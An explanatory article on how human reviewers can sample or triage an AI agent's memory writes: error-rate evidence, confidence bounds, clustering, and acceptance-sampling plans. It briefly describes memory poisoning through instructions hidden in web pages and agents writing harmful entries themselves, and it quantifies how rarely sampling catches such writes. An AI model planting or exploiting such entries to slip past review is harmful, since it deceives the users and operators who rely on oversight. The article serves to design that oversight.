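# Random sampling and risk-targeted triage in human review of AI agent memory writes

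## What are agent memory writes, and how often are they wrong?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, works through a task in steps by reading messages and files, running other software and responding to the results. The model by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next, so many agents have a persistent memory, a store of short texts outside the model where the agent saves facts about its user, notes on unfinished work and instructions for later use. A *memory write* is one addition, change or deletion that an agent makes in this store. Writes can be wrong, and some can be dangerous because a stored text may affect what the agent does days later, when nobody is looking at the original conversation.

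People can review some of an agent's memory writes, but rarely all of them. The agent's operator can choose writes at random, or give each write a *risk score* and send reviewers the writes with the highest scores. Rules or a model produce the score, which estimates how likely a write is to be bad or how much damage it would do if it were. Which method makes better use of reviewers' time depends partly on how common bad writes are, and the published evidence on their frequency is harder to interpret than its precise percentages suggest.

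### The path of a write

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system. As a conversation goes along, a language model reads the latest stretch of dialogue and extracts the important information as a few short statements. The system consolidates this information and retrieves it in later sessions.

Consolidation can change or delete existing entries. In *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026), the model reads one chunk of input and the existing memory store, then outputs a list of edits that can add a new entry, revise an old one, or remove one that no longer holds. A conventional program then applies the edits. The list may also be empty, and in *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to be more deliberate about when to hold back. It can ignore small talk, set an incomplete statement aside until more of the conversation arrives, or search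 older entries first to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

Retrieval happens later, often much later, when the user asks something new. The software searches the store for related entries and copies the best matches into the text the model receives with the question.

An ordinary remark can lead to a wrong write. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for errors in memory systems, gives the example of a user who mentions a recent fascination with parrots and adds that it has made them reconsider an earlier dislike. The correct entry is that the user likes parrots, but the entry in the example is "Dislikes parrots".

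The rest of this example is hypothetical. Two months later, the same user asks for ideas for a day out. The software retrieves the entry and adds it to the model's context, and the model leaves the aviary off its list. The list looks reasonable, so the user has no reason to complain. The entry also looks normal in the store, so a reviewer who read only those two words would approve it. To see the mistake, the reviewer would have to open the original session.

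Agents do not always act on what is in their memory. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) gave tool-using agents a memory and tested them on a range of tasks. In the hardest group of tasks, the retrieved text contained the correct and current value in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30. Some wrong entries presumably go unused in the same way. When an agent does rely on a wrong entry, though, the result can be worse than having no memory. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested this in a simulated environment with lethal squares, where an agent carried outdated notes about the layout. With GPT-4o, an agent that trusted the notes succeeded in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4%. Without any memory, it succeeded in 28.8% and died in 28.0%. The lethal squares exaggerate the harm done by outdated notes, so these figures are a poor guide to the harm a wrong entry would do in an office assistant.

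### Ordinary errors and harmful writes

The parrot entry and the stale map are *ordinary errors*, which are writes that are wrong, irrelevant or outdated without anyone intending harm. A *harmful write* is one that would lead the agent to act against the interests of its users or operators. An outsider may plant one (researchers call this memory poisoning), for instance by hiding a standing instruction in a web page the agent reads. The agent may also produce one on its own. The difference matters for review because ordinary errors are likely to be numerous and individually minor, while a single harmful write may do serious damage.

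The measurements below all concern ordinary errors and do not estimate how often harmful writes occur in normal use. They also mostly concern what an agent stored, since a fact that the agent failed to store leaves no record for a reviewer to check.

### What the measurements found

The *prevalence* of bad writes is their share of a stated group of writes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, define a nearly identical measure, the contamination rate, as the number of stored facts that fail a check against their source divided by the total number of stored facts. They add that a real deployment would have to use an audit or human review in place of that check. Their experiments start from a contamination rate of 50%, but they planted those errors themselves to test a filter, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents make errors on their own.

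HaluMem comes closer to a natural error rate, although its users are synthetic. Chen and colleagues generated 20 fictional people with jobs, health, friends and changing tastes, wrote out their lives as a sequence of events, and turned the events into long dialogues with an assistant. They kept an answer key of 14,948 memories that a good system should store. To make the task harder, they had the assistant mention false details that the user neither confirms nor denies. Each memory system processed the dialogues session by session, and GPT-4o compared its entries with the key.

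On the medium-length version, the extraction accuracy of five systems ran from 32.29% to 61.86%. On the long version, which pads the same lives with irrelevant material such as maths problems and general-knowledge questions, it ran from 25.61% to 46.01%. It is tempting to subtract from 100 and conclude that 38% to 68% of writes on the medium set were false. That would be a mistake. Accuracy in HaluMem is an average score over the $N$ entries that a system stored,

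$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j,$$

and the scoring scale includes a half mark for partial success. A score of 60% is compatible with 40% of the entries being worthless, and equally with 80% being half right and the rest perfect.

Most of Mem0's lost score on the medium set came from entries that matched nothing on the answer key, and garbled versions of real facts accounted for less. By the published counts, Mem0 stored 16,291 entries, and the 10,556 that matched something on the key averaged 86.26%. Since the overall average was 60.86%, the remaining 5,735 must have averaged only about 14%. Some of these unmatched entries will be inventions, some will be the assistant's false details taken for facts, and some may be true but trivial facts that the key left out. The averages do not separate these groups, but an operator would want to know the proportions because trivial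 entries and false ones need different fixes.

Memory systems have since exceeded the range reported in HaluMem. Kang and colleagues report that MemReader consistently outperforms existing extraction-based systems on three benchmarks, including HaluMem's medium set. This result comes from MemReader's developers, four of whom also co-wrote HaluMem, so an outside replication would be useful. A system can also score high on accuracy by storing very little, because it then has few chances to be wrong. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, AtomMem reached 87.5% on the same measure while storing 0.28% of the facts it should have stored.

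*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT records of 80 people who had requested their own data under European data-protection law and then donated it. Sixty-five of them had memory entries, 2,050 in all. A search of the preceding messages for words such as "remember" and "store" detected user requests for only 84 of these entries, or 4.1%. A keyword search will miss some unusual phrasings, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found almost the same share with a search that also tolerated misspellings, 4.64% of 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An operator therefore cannot assume that users know what is in their memory stores, let alone that they have checked it.

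Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". The 84% is the average share of words in an entry that also occur somewhere in the user's full history. That history includes earlier memory entries, so a mistake that repeats an older one would score well. The share drops to 47% when entries are compared only with the message that triggered the write. Word overlap can also hardly distinguish an entry saying that the user likes parrots from one saying that the user dislikes them.

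Their other test is more useful for estimating errors. They asked GPT-4o to rate how well each entry followed from the conversation, and checked 50 of the ratings by hand, with 93.7% agreement. Taking the full history into account, GPT-4o rated 77% of the entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. One weakly supported entry was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT had derived from a request for bands like Nirvana.

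If the last two groups count as bad writes, prevalence is about 9%, or some 185 of the 2,050 entries. That estimate could be too high, since some entries were rated low only because the judge could not see the uploaded file they came from. It could also be too low, because an entry can follow from the conversation and still mislead. Zaman and Hoque describe how ChatGPT turned passing complaints into lasting traits, such as recording that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Such an entry can be accurate when written and false a month later, and comparing it with the conversation would not reveal the error. They do not count how often this happens. They also note that OpenAI has since introduced a background process, called "dreaming", that synthesises memory from many conversations. Both sets of donated records come from the older mechanism, so neither gives an error rate for the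 new one.

The lowest figures come from Yang and colleagues. They ran TrustMem on 463 test cases and had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, inspect each *memory transition*, meaning everything that changed in the store after one chunk of input. The judge model found an omission in 8.08% of transitions, a corrupted fact in 0.14% and an unsupported fact in 0.01%. Much of the material is encyclopedia passages, medical abstracts and classification exercises, which contain fewer changes of mind than personal conversations do. The training also rewarded TrustMem for satisfying another language model on coverage, preservation and faithfulness, which are nearly the opposites of the three errors. Such training should lower the rates of those errors, but the low rates are weaker evidence about kinds of mistakes that neither model checked for.

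### Why the rates do not share a scale

Yang and colleagues' results give the clearest reason not to compare these numbers directly. TrustMem had unsupported facts in 0.01% of transitions, but when they also ran it on HaluMem, it scored 67.81% for extraction accuracy on the medium set.

The difference in counting units cannot account for a gap of that size. A transition that bundles several writes has more chances to contain an error than a single write, which should raise the rate per transition, although transitions in which the agent changed nothing lower it. The larger differences are probably in what counts as an error and in the material. HaluMem scores entries about a person's changing life, with misleading information in the dialogue, and penalizes surplus entries. The transition test checks whether an update dropped, distorted or invented something relative to the passage the system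 had just read.

Other studies report error rates only for cases chosen to study a known weakness, and these rates can look alarming when quoted without that context. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored after being fed a conversation history. Among stored proposals that nobody had acknowledged, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed information or as facts about the user. Hermes kept the old value in 27% to 47% of the cases where a value had been revised. These percentages can't be read as error rates for all writes, because unacknowledged proposals and revised values may be a small part of what an agent stores.

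Averaging these results would therefore be meaningless. An operator can conclude from them that ordinary errors are probably not rare, that 9% of a store is a believable figure for one consumer product at one time, and that changing the definition of an error can change the rate several-fold. The operator won't know the error rate in their own store until someone samples it.

### An invented week of writes

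To compare ways of choosing which writes to review, suppose an agent service makes 10,000 memory writes a week. Of these, 2,000 (20%) are ordinary errors and another 20 (0.2%) are harmful. All these numbers are invented. The 20% error rate is about twice the rough ChatGPT figure and well within the range the HaluMem scores would allow, but no measurement supports the number of harmful writes.

The *review budget*, the number of writes people can examine in the period, is 300. It is small because a reviewer often has to read the conversation behind a write to judge it, and an agent produces writes much faster than people can review them. Eight annotators took ten days to check 700 sessions from Chen and colleagues' dialogue data.

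Reviewers receive the 300 writes with the highest risk scores that week. These are the *flagged writes*, and the other 9,700 are the *unflagged remainder*. In the invented week, the flagged writes include 16 of the 20 harmful ones.

| Group (invented example) | Writes | Harmful writes | Prevalence of harmful writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All writes | 10,000 | 20 | 0.20% |
| Flagged writes | 300 | 16 | 5.33% |
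| Unflagged remainder | 9,700 | 4 | 0.04% |

*Recall* is the share of all bad writes that the risk score flags. For harmful writes, it is 16 out of 20, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged writes that are bad. If only harmful writes count as bad, it is 16 out of 300, or 5.3%. Harmful writes are so rare that even a score that finds most of them can flag mostly other writes. Counting any ordinary errors among the flagged writes as bad would raise precision, so both measures should be reported with the kind of bad write they cover.

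The same words have other meanings in the literature on memory systems. In HaluMem, recall is the share of facts worth storing that a system stored, while in Zhang and Li's work it is the share of correct facts that their filter lets through. A system can do well on either measure and still be poor at picking out bad writes for human review.

Reviewers can use a sample of writes to catch bad ones, so that somebody can correct or delete them before the agent acts on them, or to estimate how many there are. In the example, the risk score is much better than random sampling for catching harmful writes. The 300 writes it flags include 16 harmful ones, whereas 300 writes drawn at random would contain 0.6 on average, along with about 60 ordinary errors. An operator also needs to know how many bad writes there are in order to decide whether the agent is fit for use, whether a change to the software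 helped, or whether the risk score works. The flagged writes are a poor guide to that number because they were selected for being unusual. Even the recall of 80% can be calculated only because the example stipulates a total of 20 harmful writes. Reviewers who saw only the 300 flagged writes would learn that at least 16 harmful writes had arrived that week, but not how many more were among the unflagged writes.

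## What can a uniform random sample establish about the error rate?

A *uniform random sample* gives every write in the week the same known chance of review, so the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all 10,000 writes, including those that triage by risk score would have skipped. To draw the sample, the operator numbers every write the agent made that week and uses a random-number generator to pick 300 different numbers. Reviewers examine those 300 writes and record a verdict on each. The operator then calculates which error rates for all 10,000 writes are compatible with the verdicts.

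Reviewers should not pick the writes themselves, even if they try to avoid any pattern. Inspectors of plant shipments call this haphazard sampling. Their international standard, the IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), does not count it as statistical sampling, because unconscious bias can make the sample unrepresentative to an unknown degree. For example, someone scrolling through a log of memory writes might stop more often at short sessions.

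All the arithmetic below assumes that reviewers recognise every bad write they examine.

### Estimating a common error rate

A typical sample of 300 from the invented week contains 60 ordinary errors, so the estimate is 60/300, or 20%. The usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{300}} \approx 0.045,$$

where $\hat p$ is the error rate in the sample and $n$ is the number of writes reviewed. The operator can report 20% plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. If the operator repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

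This is precise enough to tell a 20% error rate from a 10% one, but less useful for judging whether a software update helped. Suppose an update cuts the rate from 20% to 16%, and the operator compares samples of 300 each from before and after. The difference between the samples has a margin of error of more than 6 points, and the operator would miss the improvement about three times in four. Halving a margin takes four times as many reviews, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

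The total number of writes hardly affects the margin of error. Drawing 300 from a list of 10,000 shrinks the margin from 4.53 points to 4.46, and with a million writes it would still be about 4.5. It therefore makes little sense to review a fixed percentage of writes to estimate the error rate. IPPC gives an example in which 10% of the units in a shipment carry pests and inspectors always check 2% of the units. In a shipment of 100 units, they check two and have a 19% chance of finding an infested one. In a shipment of 3,000, they check 60 and the chance is 99.8%.

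The formula above gives the Wald interval. It works tolerably for 60 errors in 300, but *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) advises against it for general use because the share of its intervals that contain the true rate is erratic. The standard alternative is the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Its lower limit is the rate at which a sample would have only a 2.5% chance of containing 60 or more errors, and its upper limit is the rate at which a sample would have only a 2.5% chance of containing 60 or fewer. Here it runs from 15.6% to 25.0%, barely different from the Wald interval. The name "exact" is slightly misleading. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2012) explains that it means the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, and that guaranteeing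 this often makes the interval wider than it needs to be.

The choice of interval matters a good deal for rare events. If the sample contains one harmful write, the Wald interval runs from −0.3% to 1.0%, although a rate cannot be negative. The exact interval runs from 0.008% to 1.84%, so the week could contain between one and about 180 harmful writes. A margin of one percentage point is small relative to an error rate of 20% but five times the 0.2% rate of harmful writes. This is why *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) defines the margin of error relative to the proportion.

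### When the sample contains no harmful writes

If 20 of 10,000 writes are harmful, about 54% of random samples of 300 will contain none of them. For those samples, the Wald formula gives an estimate of 0% with a margin of error of zero, even though the true rate is 0.2%.

The operator can instead work out how common harmful writes could be before a clean sample became implausible. If a share $p$ of all writes is harmful, one write drawn at random is harmless with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent draws are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. The *upper bound* is the value of $p$ at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

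$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to use it and reviewed published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, recommend the exact formula because it also works at confidence levels other than 95%.

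| Writes reviewed, none harmful | Exact upper bound | Rule of three | Most harmful writes still compatible, out of 10,000 (invented example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.87% | 5% | 485 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 97 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 8 |

The last column accounts for the list being finite. Reviewers who find no harmful writes in 3,000 of 10,000 have already seen 30% of the list, which leaves fewer writes that could be harmful, so the bound is 8 rather than the rule of three's 10. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) provides exact intervals for the number of bad items in a finite list, however many the sample contains.

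A clean sample of 300 thus allows the operator to claim that fewer than 1% of the week's writes were harmful. This is useful because it rules out harmful writes being as common as ordinary errors. But the week's writes could still include 97 harmful ones, almost five times the 20 in the example, or none. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of those 20, reviewers would have to examine about 1,390 writes, more than four times their budget.

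The bound above puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. Many programs instead calculate a two-sided 95% interval, with 2.5% at each end, and keep the same upper limit when reviewers find no errors. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that this limit is a 97.5% bound. For 300 clean reviews it is 1.2% instead of 1.0%, so two teams with identical data can report different "95%" bounds.

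The upper bound is also not the most likely rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to using it as a cautious estimate in later calculations. An operator who did so here would plan for about 100 harmful writes a week when there are 20, and might spend money on the wrong problem. Winkler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian analysis, which combines the sample with what people already know about the rate (the prior). They admit that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice. With 300 clean reviews, two common choices, the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, give average estimates of 0.33% and 0.17%, or 33 and 17 harmful writes a week. Since no one has good prior information on how often agents make harmful writes, the upper bound seems safer to report, as long as readers do not mistake it for an estimate.

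### The chance of catching a harmful write

A uniform random sample measures the error rate, but its usefulness for catching harmful writes depends on the share of all writes that people review.

Suppose the list has $N$ writes, $K$ of them harmful, and reviewers draw $n$ without putting any back. The number of harmful writes in the sample then follows the hypergeometric distribution. The chance of drawing at least one is

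$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}},$$

where the fraction divides the number of possible samples with no harmful write by the number of all possible samples. A simpler approximation starts from a single harmful write, which escapes the sample with probability $1-n/N$. If the $K$ harmful writes escaped independently of one another, the chance of drawing at least one would be

$$1 - \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^K.$$

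They are not quite independent, because each place in the sample can go to only one write, but with these numbers the two formulas agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point. In the invented week, $n/N$ is 300/10,000, or 3%. The chance of drawing at least one harmful write is 3% if there is one, about 26% if there are 10, about 46% if there are 20, and about 95% if there are 100.

Random review at this rate does almost nothing to clean up the memory. Reviewers catch $Kn/N$ errors on average, which is 0.6 of the 20. In about a third of weeks they would find exactly one, leaving 19 in the store.

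A source that steadily produces a few harmful writes can go unnoticed for a long time. If one compromised web page leads the agent to make one harmful write every week, and reviewers draw a fresh 3% sample each week, the average wait until they draw one of these writes is 1/0.03, or about 33 weeks. Reviewers would find half of such sources within 23 weeks, but one in twenty would go undetected for more than 98 weeks. If 20 harmful writes arrived every week instead, the average wait for the first would be just over two weeks. Once reviewers find one harmful write, they can trace it to its origin and look for others, but the earlier ones will have been in the agent's memory until then.

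If the service grew to 100,000 writes a week and reviewers still checked 300, the estimate of the ordinary error rate would be as precise as before. But with one harmful write a week, the average wait before one appeared in the sample would rise from 33 weeks to 333.

### Missing writes and changing rates

The calculations cover only the writes on the list. An operator who lists the current contents of the store will miss deletions and entries that the agent has since overwritten. The list may also miss writes by a background process that rewrites memory between sessions, since that process may keep a separate log or none. Suppose the list omits 500 of the 10,000 writes. A sample of 300 with no harmful writes still bounds the harmful share of the other 9,500 at about 1%, but all 500 missing writes could be harmful, so the bound for the whole week rises to about 6%. Reviewing more of the listed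 writes cannot bring it below 5%. Lowering it further requires checking the list for missing writes, for example by comparing it with the changes in the store between two backups.

A complete list can also mix periods that differ. Suppose an update late in the invented week raises the error rate from 15% to 40%, affecting the last 2,000 writes. There are 1,200 errors before the update and 800 after it, so the weekly rate is still 20%. A sample spread over the whole week estimates that average correctly, but the average doesn't match the agent's error rate before or after the update. IPPC asks inspectors to sample goods separately if they differ in origin, grower or treatment, and a new software version is a similar reason to split the list. Splitting makes the estimates less precise, because only about 60 of the 300 sampled writes would come from after the update. The estimated error rate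 for the new version would be 40%, plus or minus 12 points. If none of those 60 writes were harmful, the upper bound on the new version's rate of harmful writes would be close to 5%, compared with 1% for the whole week.

For the same reason, a clean sample from last week's writes puts no upper bound on the error rate in next week's. The operator can extend the result only by assuming that the agent, its users and any attackers will behave as they did last week.

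### Reviewing whole sessions

Reviewers who open a session to judge one write could also check everything else the agent saved in it. Suppose the 10,000 writes come from 1,000 sessions of ten writes each, and reviewers draw 30 sessions at random and check all 300 writes in them. Each write still has a 3% chance of review, but these 300 writes usually provide less information than 300 chosen individually, because writes from the same session tend to be alike. For example, one early misunderstanding can produce several wrong notes.

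Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes the standard correction for animals sampled by herd. The *design effect* is

$$D = 1 + (m-1)r,$$

where $m$ is the number of units examined in each cluster and $r$, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. At $r=0$, writes from one session are no more alike than any others, and at $r=1$ each session is either entirely good or entirely bad. Dividing the number of reviews by $D$ gives the effective sample size.

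With ten writes per session and an invented $r$ of 0.2, $D$ is $1+9\times0.2=2.8$. The 300 reviews are then equivalent to about 107 independent ones, and the margin around the 20% error rate grows from 4.5 to 7.6 percentage points. Real sessions vary in length, which increases $D$. If session lengths had a standard deviation equal to their mean of ten, the formula Stevenson gives for unequal clusters would put $D$ at 4.8 and the effective sample size at about 63.

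Operators would need to estimate $r$ from their own reviews. Stevenson puts typical values for non-communicable diseases between 0 and 0.05 and describes values above 0.4 as uncommon, but these values come from herds of cattle and are a poor guide to an agent's sessions. Tests of language models are a closer comparison. *evalci* (2026), citing earlier work by Miller, reports that when researchers run a model several times on the same question, standard errors that account for the repetition can be more than three times the naive ones. A threefold standard error corresponds to a design effect of nine.

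Clustering affects rare harmful writes most. If all 20 are in two sessions, a draw of 30 sessions out of 1,000 has only a 5.9% chance of including either session, whereas 300 individually drawn writes have a 46% chance of including at least one harmful write. The average catch is still 0.6 a week, but reviewers would typically find nothing for many weeks and then ten or twenty at once. An operator who applied the rule of three to those clean weeks would be badly overconfident in the resulting upper bound.

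The fix is to draw individual writes from the full list. If inspectors draw single units at random, the hypergeometric formula holds however the infested units are arranged, as one reviewer pointed out in comments on the draft standard that IPPC published. The standard is therefore too sweeping when it states that clustering of infested units always lowers the chance of finding an infestation. That warning applies to inspectors who take whole boxes.

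If opening 300 sessions would take too long, sampling a few writes from many sessions is better than sampling many writes from a few. Three writes from each of 100 sessions would give a design effect of 1.4 and an effective sample of about 214. The *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* preferred adding places to examining more people in each place for the same reason.

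### Repeated looks at the results

Reviewers finish the 300 writes one by one, and an operator who can see a running total of errors will want to act on it early. Reviewers should correct or delete each bad write as soon as they find it, but using the running total to decide when to stop sampling can bias the estimated error rate.

Suppose the operator considers a 20% error rate acceptable and plans to raise an alarm if the sample's rate is significantly higher. A conventional test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in about 5% of cases if the operator applies it once, after a number of reviews fixed in advance. If the operator instead applies it after every few reviews and stops at the first significant result, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that, under typical conditions, someone who continues for long enough is certain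 to get one. In simulations of several stopping rules, *Always Valid Inference* (2015) found false-alarm rates more than double the nominal level at 10,000 observations.

Redrawing samples until one is clean, and reporting only that one, is just as risky. If 1% of writes are harmful, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no harmful writes. An operator who keeps redrawing has about a 40% chance of getting a clean sample within ten attempts. The report would then claim an upper bound of 1% at 95% confidence, when the actual confidence is far lower. The IPPC forbids inspectors to repeat a correctly performed sampling in the hope of a different result.

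The simplest protection is to fix the sample size beforehand and calculate the interval once. Operators who need to watch the running total can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals built so that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true rate. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) derives such sequences for finite lists, such as a week of writes. In one of its examples, someone drawing balls from an urn can stop after 61 and conclude with 95% confidence that green balls outnumber red ones, without having chosen 61 in advance. These intervals are wider than a conventional interval at any given point, so an operator who will look only once is better off with the conventional one.

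## What do factory inspection and financial auditing add?

An operator who has estimated an error rate must still decide whether to keep the week's writes in the memory store. Factories make such decisions by *acceptance sampling*, which fixes in advance how many items to inspect and how many defective ones to tolerate. Auditors use related rules for samples of company records, and their standards also limit what they may conclude from items they picked on purpose.

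### Accepting or rejecting a week of writes

In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), Dodge and Romig used probability theory to protect buyers from bad batches at the lowest inspection cost. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) contains ready-made sampling plans that the Bell telephone system was already using.

A *lot* is a group of items from a common source, such as a day's production, that inspectors accept or reject together. The invented week's 10,000 writes form one lot. Inspectors draw a random sample of $n$ items and accept the lot if the sample contains no more than $c$ bad ones, where $c$ is the *acceptance number*. Otherwise they inspect every remaining item and correct or replace the bad ones.

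Such a rule can accept a lot it should have stopped, or stop one that was fine. The *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting a lot whose prevalence of bad items has just reached the tolerable limit. The *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting a lot of normal quality. A plan's *operating characteristic curve* shows the chance of acceptance at every true prevalence $p$. For a lot much larger than the sample, that chance is

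$$P_a(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

When $c=0$, this reduces to $(1-p)^n$, the formula behind the rule of three. The table shows the curve for two plans, calculated exactly for a list of 10,000 writes, where the bad items are harmful writes.

| Harmful writes among 10,000 (invented example) | Chance of acceptance, $n=300$, $c=0$ | Chance of acceptance, $n=300$, $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|
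| 10 (0.1%) | 74% | 97% |
| 20 (0.2%) | 54% | 88% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 22% | 55% |
| 100 (1%) | 5% | 19% |

The stricter plan accepts the invented week, which has 20 harmful writes, more than half the time. If the operator regarded ten harmful writes a week as normal, the producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting a normal week, would be 26%. Allowing one harmful write in the sample cuts that risk to 3% but raises the chance of accepting a week with 100 harmful writes from 5% to 19%. Only a larger sample can lower both risks.

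For ordinary errors, 300 reviews are enough. Suppose the operator will tolerate a 20% error rate but wants to stop a week at 30%. A plan with $c=72$ accepts about 96% of weeks at 20%, a little more than a third at 25%, and about 1% at 30%.

Dodge and Romig also allow *double sampling*, in which inspectors draw a second sample if the first is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. This differs from redrawing until a sample comes out clean, because the plan specifies the second sample beforehand and the final decision counts the bad items in both samples.

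### The cost of rejecting a lot

Dodge and Romig show that a sampling plan that tolerates no defective items can require more inspection than one that tolerates a few. They take lots of 1,000 pieces that normally contain 0.45% defective ones, and require that a lot with 3% defective have a 10% chance of being accepted (the consumer's risk). Inspectors can meet that requirement by drawing 75 pieces and tolerating no defects, or by drawing 170 and tolerating two. With the smaller sample, they reject 28.7% of normal lots and must inspect the rest of each rejected lot, which brings the average to 340 pieces per lot. With the larger sample, they reject only 4.2% and inspect an average of 205 pieces.

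With a fixed review budget, the operator cannot inspect rejected lots. The plan with $n=300$ and $c=0$ would reject the invented week 46% of the time and then require another 9,700 reviews. That averages about 4,700 reviews a week, nearly 16 times the budget.

This also removes the best-known guarantee of acceptance sampling, the *average outgoing quality limit* (AOQL), which is the highest average share of bad items that can remain after inspection, however bad the incoming lots are. For this plan it would be about 0.12%, or 12 harmful writes in 10,000. The limit exists because inspectors nearly always reject a very bad lot and then remove all its bad items. Reviewers who correct only what they find in the sample remove 3% of the harmful writes on average, whether there are 20 or 2,000.

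After rejecting a batch, the operator therefore needs a response that takes less work than reading every entry. The operator could restore the store from a backup, or withhold the week's new entries until someone traces the harmful one to its source. Either option would discard or delay thousands of correct entries, so the producer's risk matters as much here as in a factory. Dodge and Romig caution that sampling may not suit vital characteristics if inspectors can feasibly check every item.

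Hald (1978), in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*, objects to a common practice of choosing a plan by fixing the two risks at chosen quality levels without regard to lot size. If the invented service grew to 100,000 writes a week, a sample of 300 would still have a consumer's risk of about 5% at a prevalence of 1%, but each mistaken acceptance would let through about 1,000 harmful writes instead of 100.

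ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), is the current international standard for inspecting successive lots and replaced a 1999 edition. Its scope includes records and administrative procedures, so it could plausibly apply to a log of writes. The user chooses an *acceptance quality limit*, the worst tolerable average rate of bad items over a continuing series of lots. Inspection becomes stricter if quality deteriorates and lighter if it stays good. Under a traditional version of this rule, inspectors switch to tightened inspection after rejecting two of five consecutive lots.

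Looking at several weeks together helps detect rare harmful writes. At 20 harmful writes a week, any single week is more likely to pass than fail the $c=0$ plan, but the plan would reject at least two of five weeks about 75% of the time. A rule that reacts to two rejections in five weeks would also react to a steady ten harmful writes a week about 39% of the time. Tightening usually means keeping the sample size and lowering $c$, but an operator already at $c=0$ can only review more writes, which is hard to do on a fixed budget.

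ISO intends the standard for lots from one producer using one process, and asks users to apply it separately to each producer or process if there are several. An operator who divides 300 reviews equally among ten different agents, each making 1,000 writes a week, would have 30 reviews for each. With $c=0$, a lot in which 1% of writes are harmful would pass about 74% of the time with a sample of 30, compared with 5% with a sample of 300.

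### Writes that arrive one at a time

Agents write to memory in a continuous stream, so dividing the writes into weekly batches is arbitrary. In 1943, Dodge published an inspection plan for continuous production, now called CSP-1. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it, the inspector checks every item until $i$ in a row are good, then checks only a fraction $f$ of the items until one is bad, and then goes back to checking every item.

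The average fraction inspected follows from the lengths of the two phases. If each item is bad with probability $p$, independently of the others, the inspector needs on average

$$u = \frac{1-(1-p)^i}{p(1-p)^i}$$

items to get $i$ good ones in a row. The sampling phase then lasts $v = 1/(fp)$ items on average, because the inspector finds a bad item with probability $fp$ at each step. The inspector checks all $u$ items in the first phase and a fraction $f$ of the $v$ items in the second, so the long-run average is

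$$F = \frac{u+fv}{u+v} = \frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-p)^i}.$$

Mayureesawan compared this formula with simulated production runs and found it a very good approximation for runs of at least 2,000 items.

Suppose the operator sets $f$ at 3% and $i$ at 100, and counts only harmful writes as bad. At the invented prevalence of 0.2%, reviewers would check about 111 writes in a row before switching to sampling. They would then sample from about 16,700 writes, more than a week and a half of output, before finding the next harmful one.

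| Prevalence of harmful writes (invented) | Average share reviewed | Reviews per 10,000 writes | Prevalence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.6% | 364 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 7.8% | 779 | 0.92% |
| 2% | 18.9% | 1,891 | 1.62% |
| 5% | 83.9% | 8,393 | 0.80% |

CSP-1 thus does little about a low, steady rate of harmful writes. It does protect against a large deterioration, because prevalence after correction peaks at about 1.8% and then falls as full checks take over. That protection requires many more reviews when the agent gets worse. Even when only 0.2% of writes are harmful, the plan needs an average of 364 reviews a week, which exceeds the budget of 300. The operator could stay within budget at that rate by lowering the sampling fraction $f$ to about 2.5%, but no such adjustment would supply the 8,393 reviews needed when 5% of writes are harmful.

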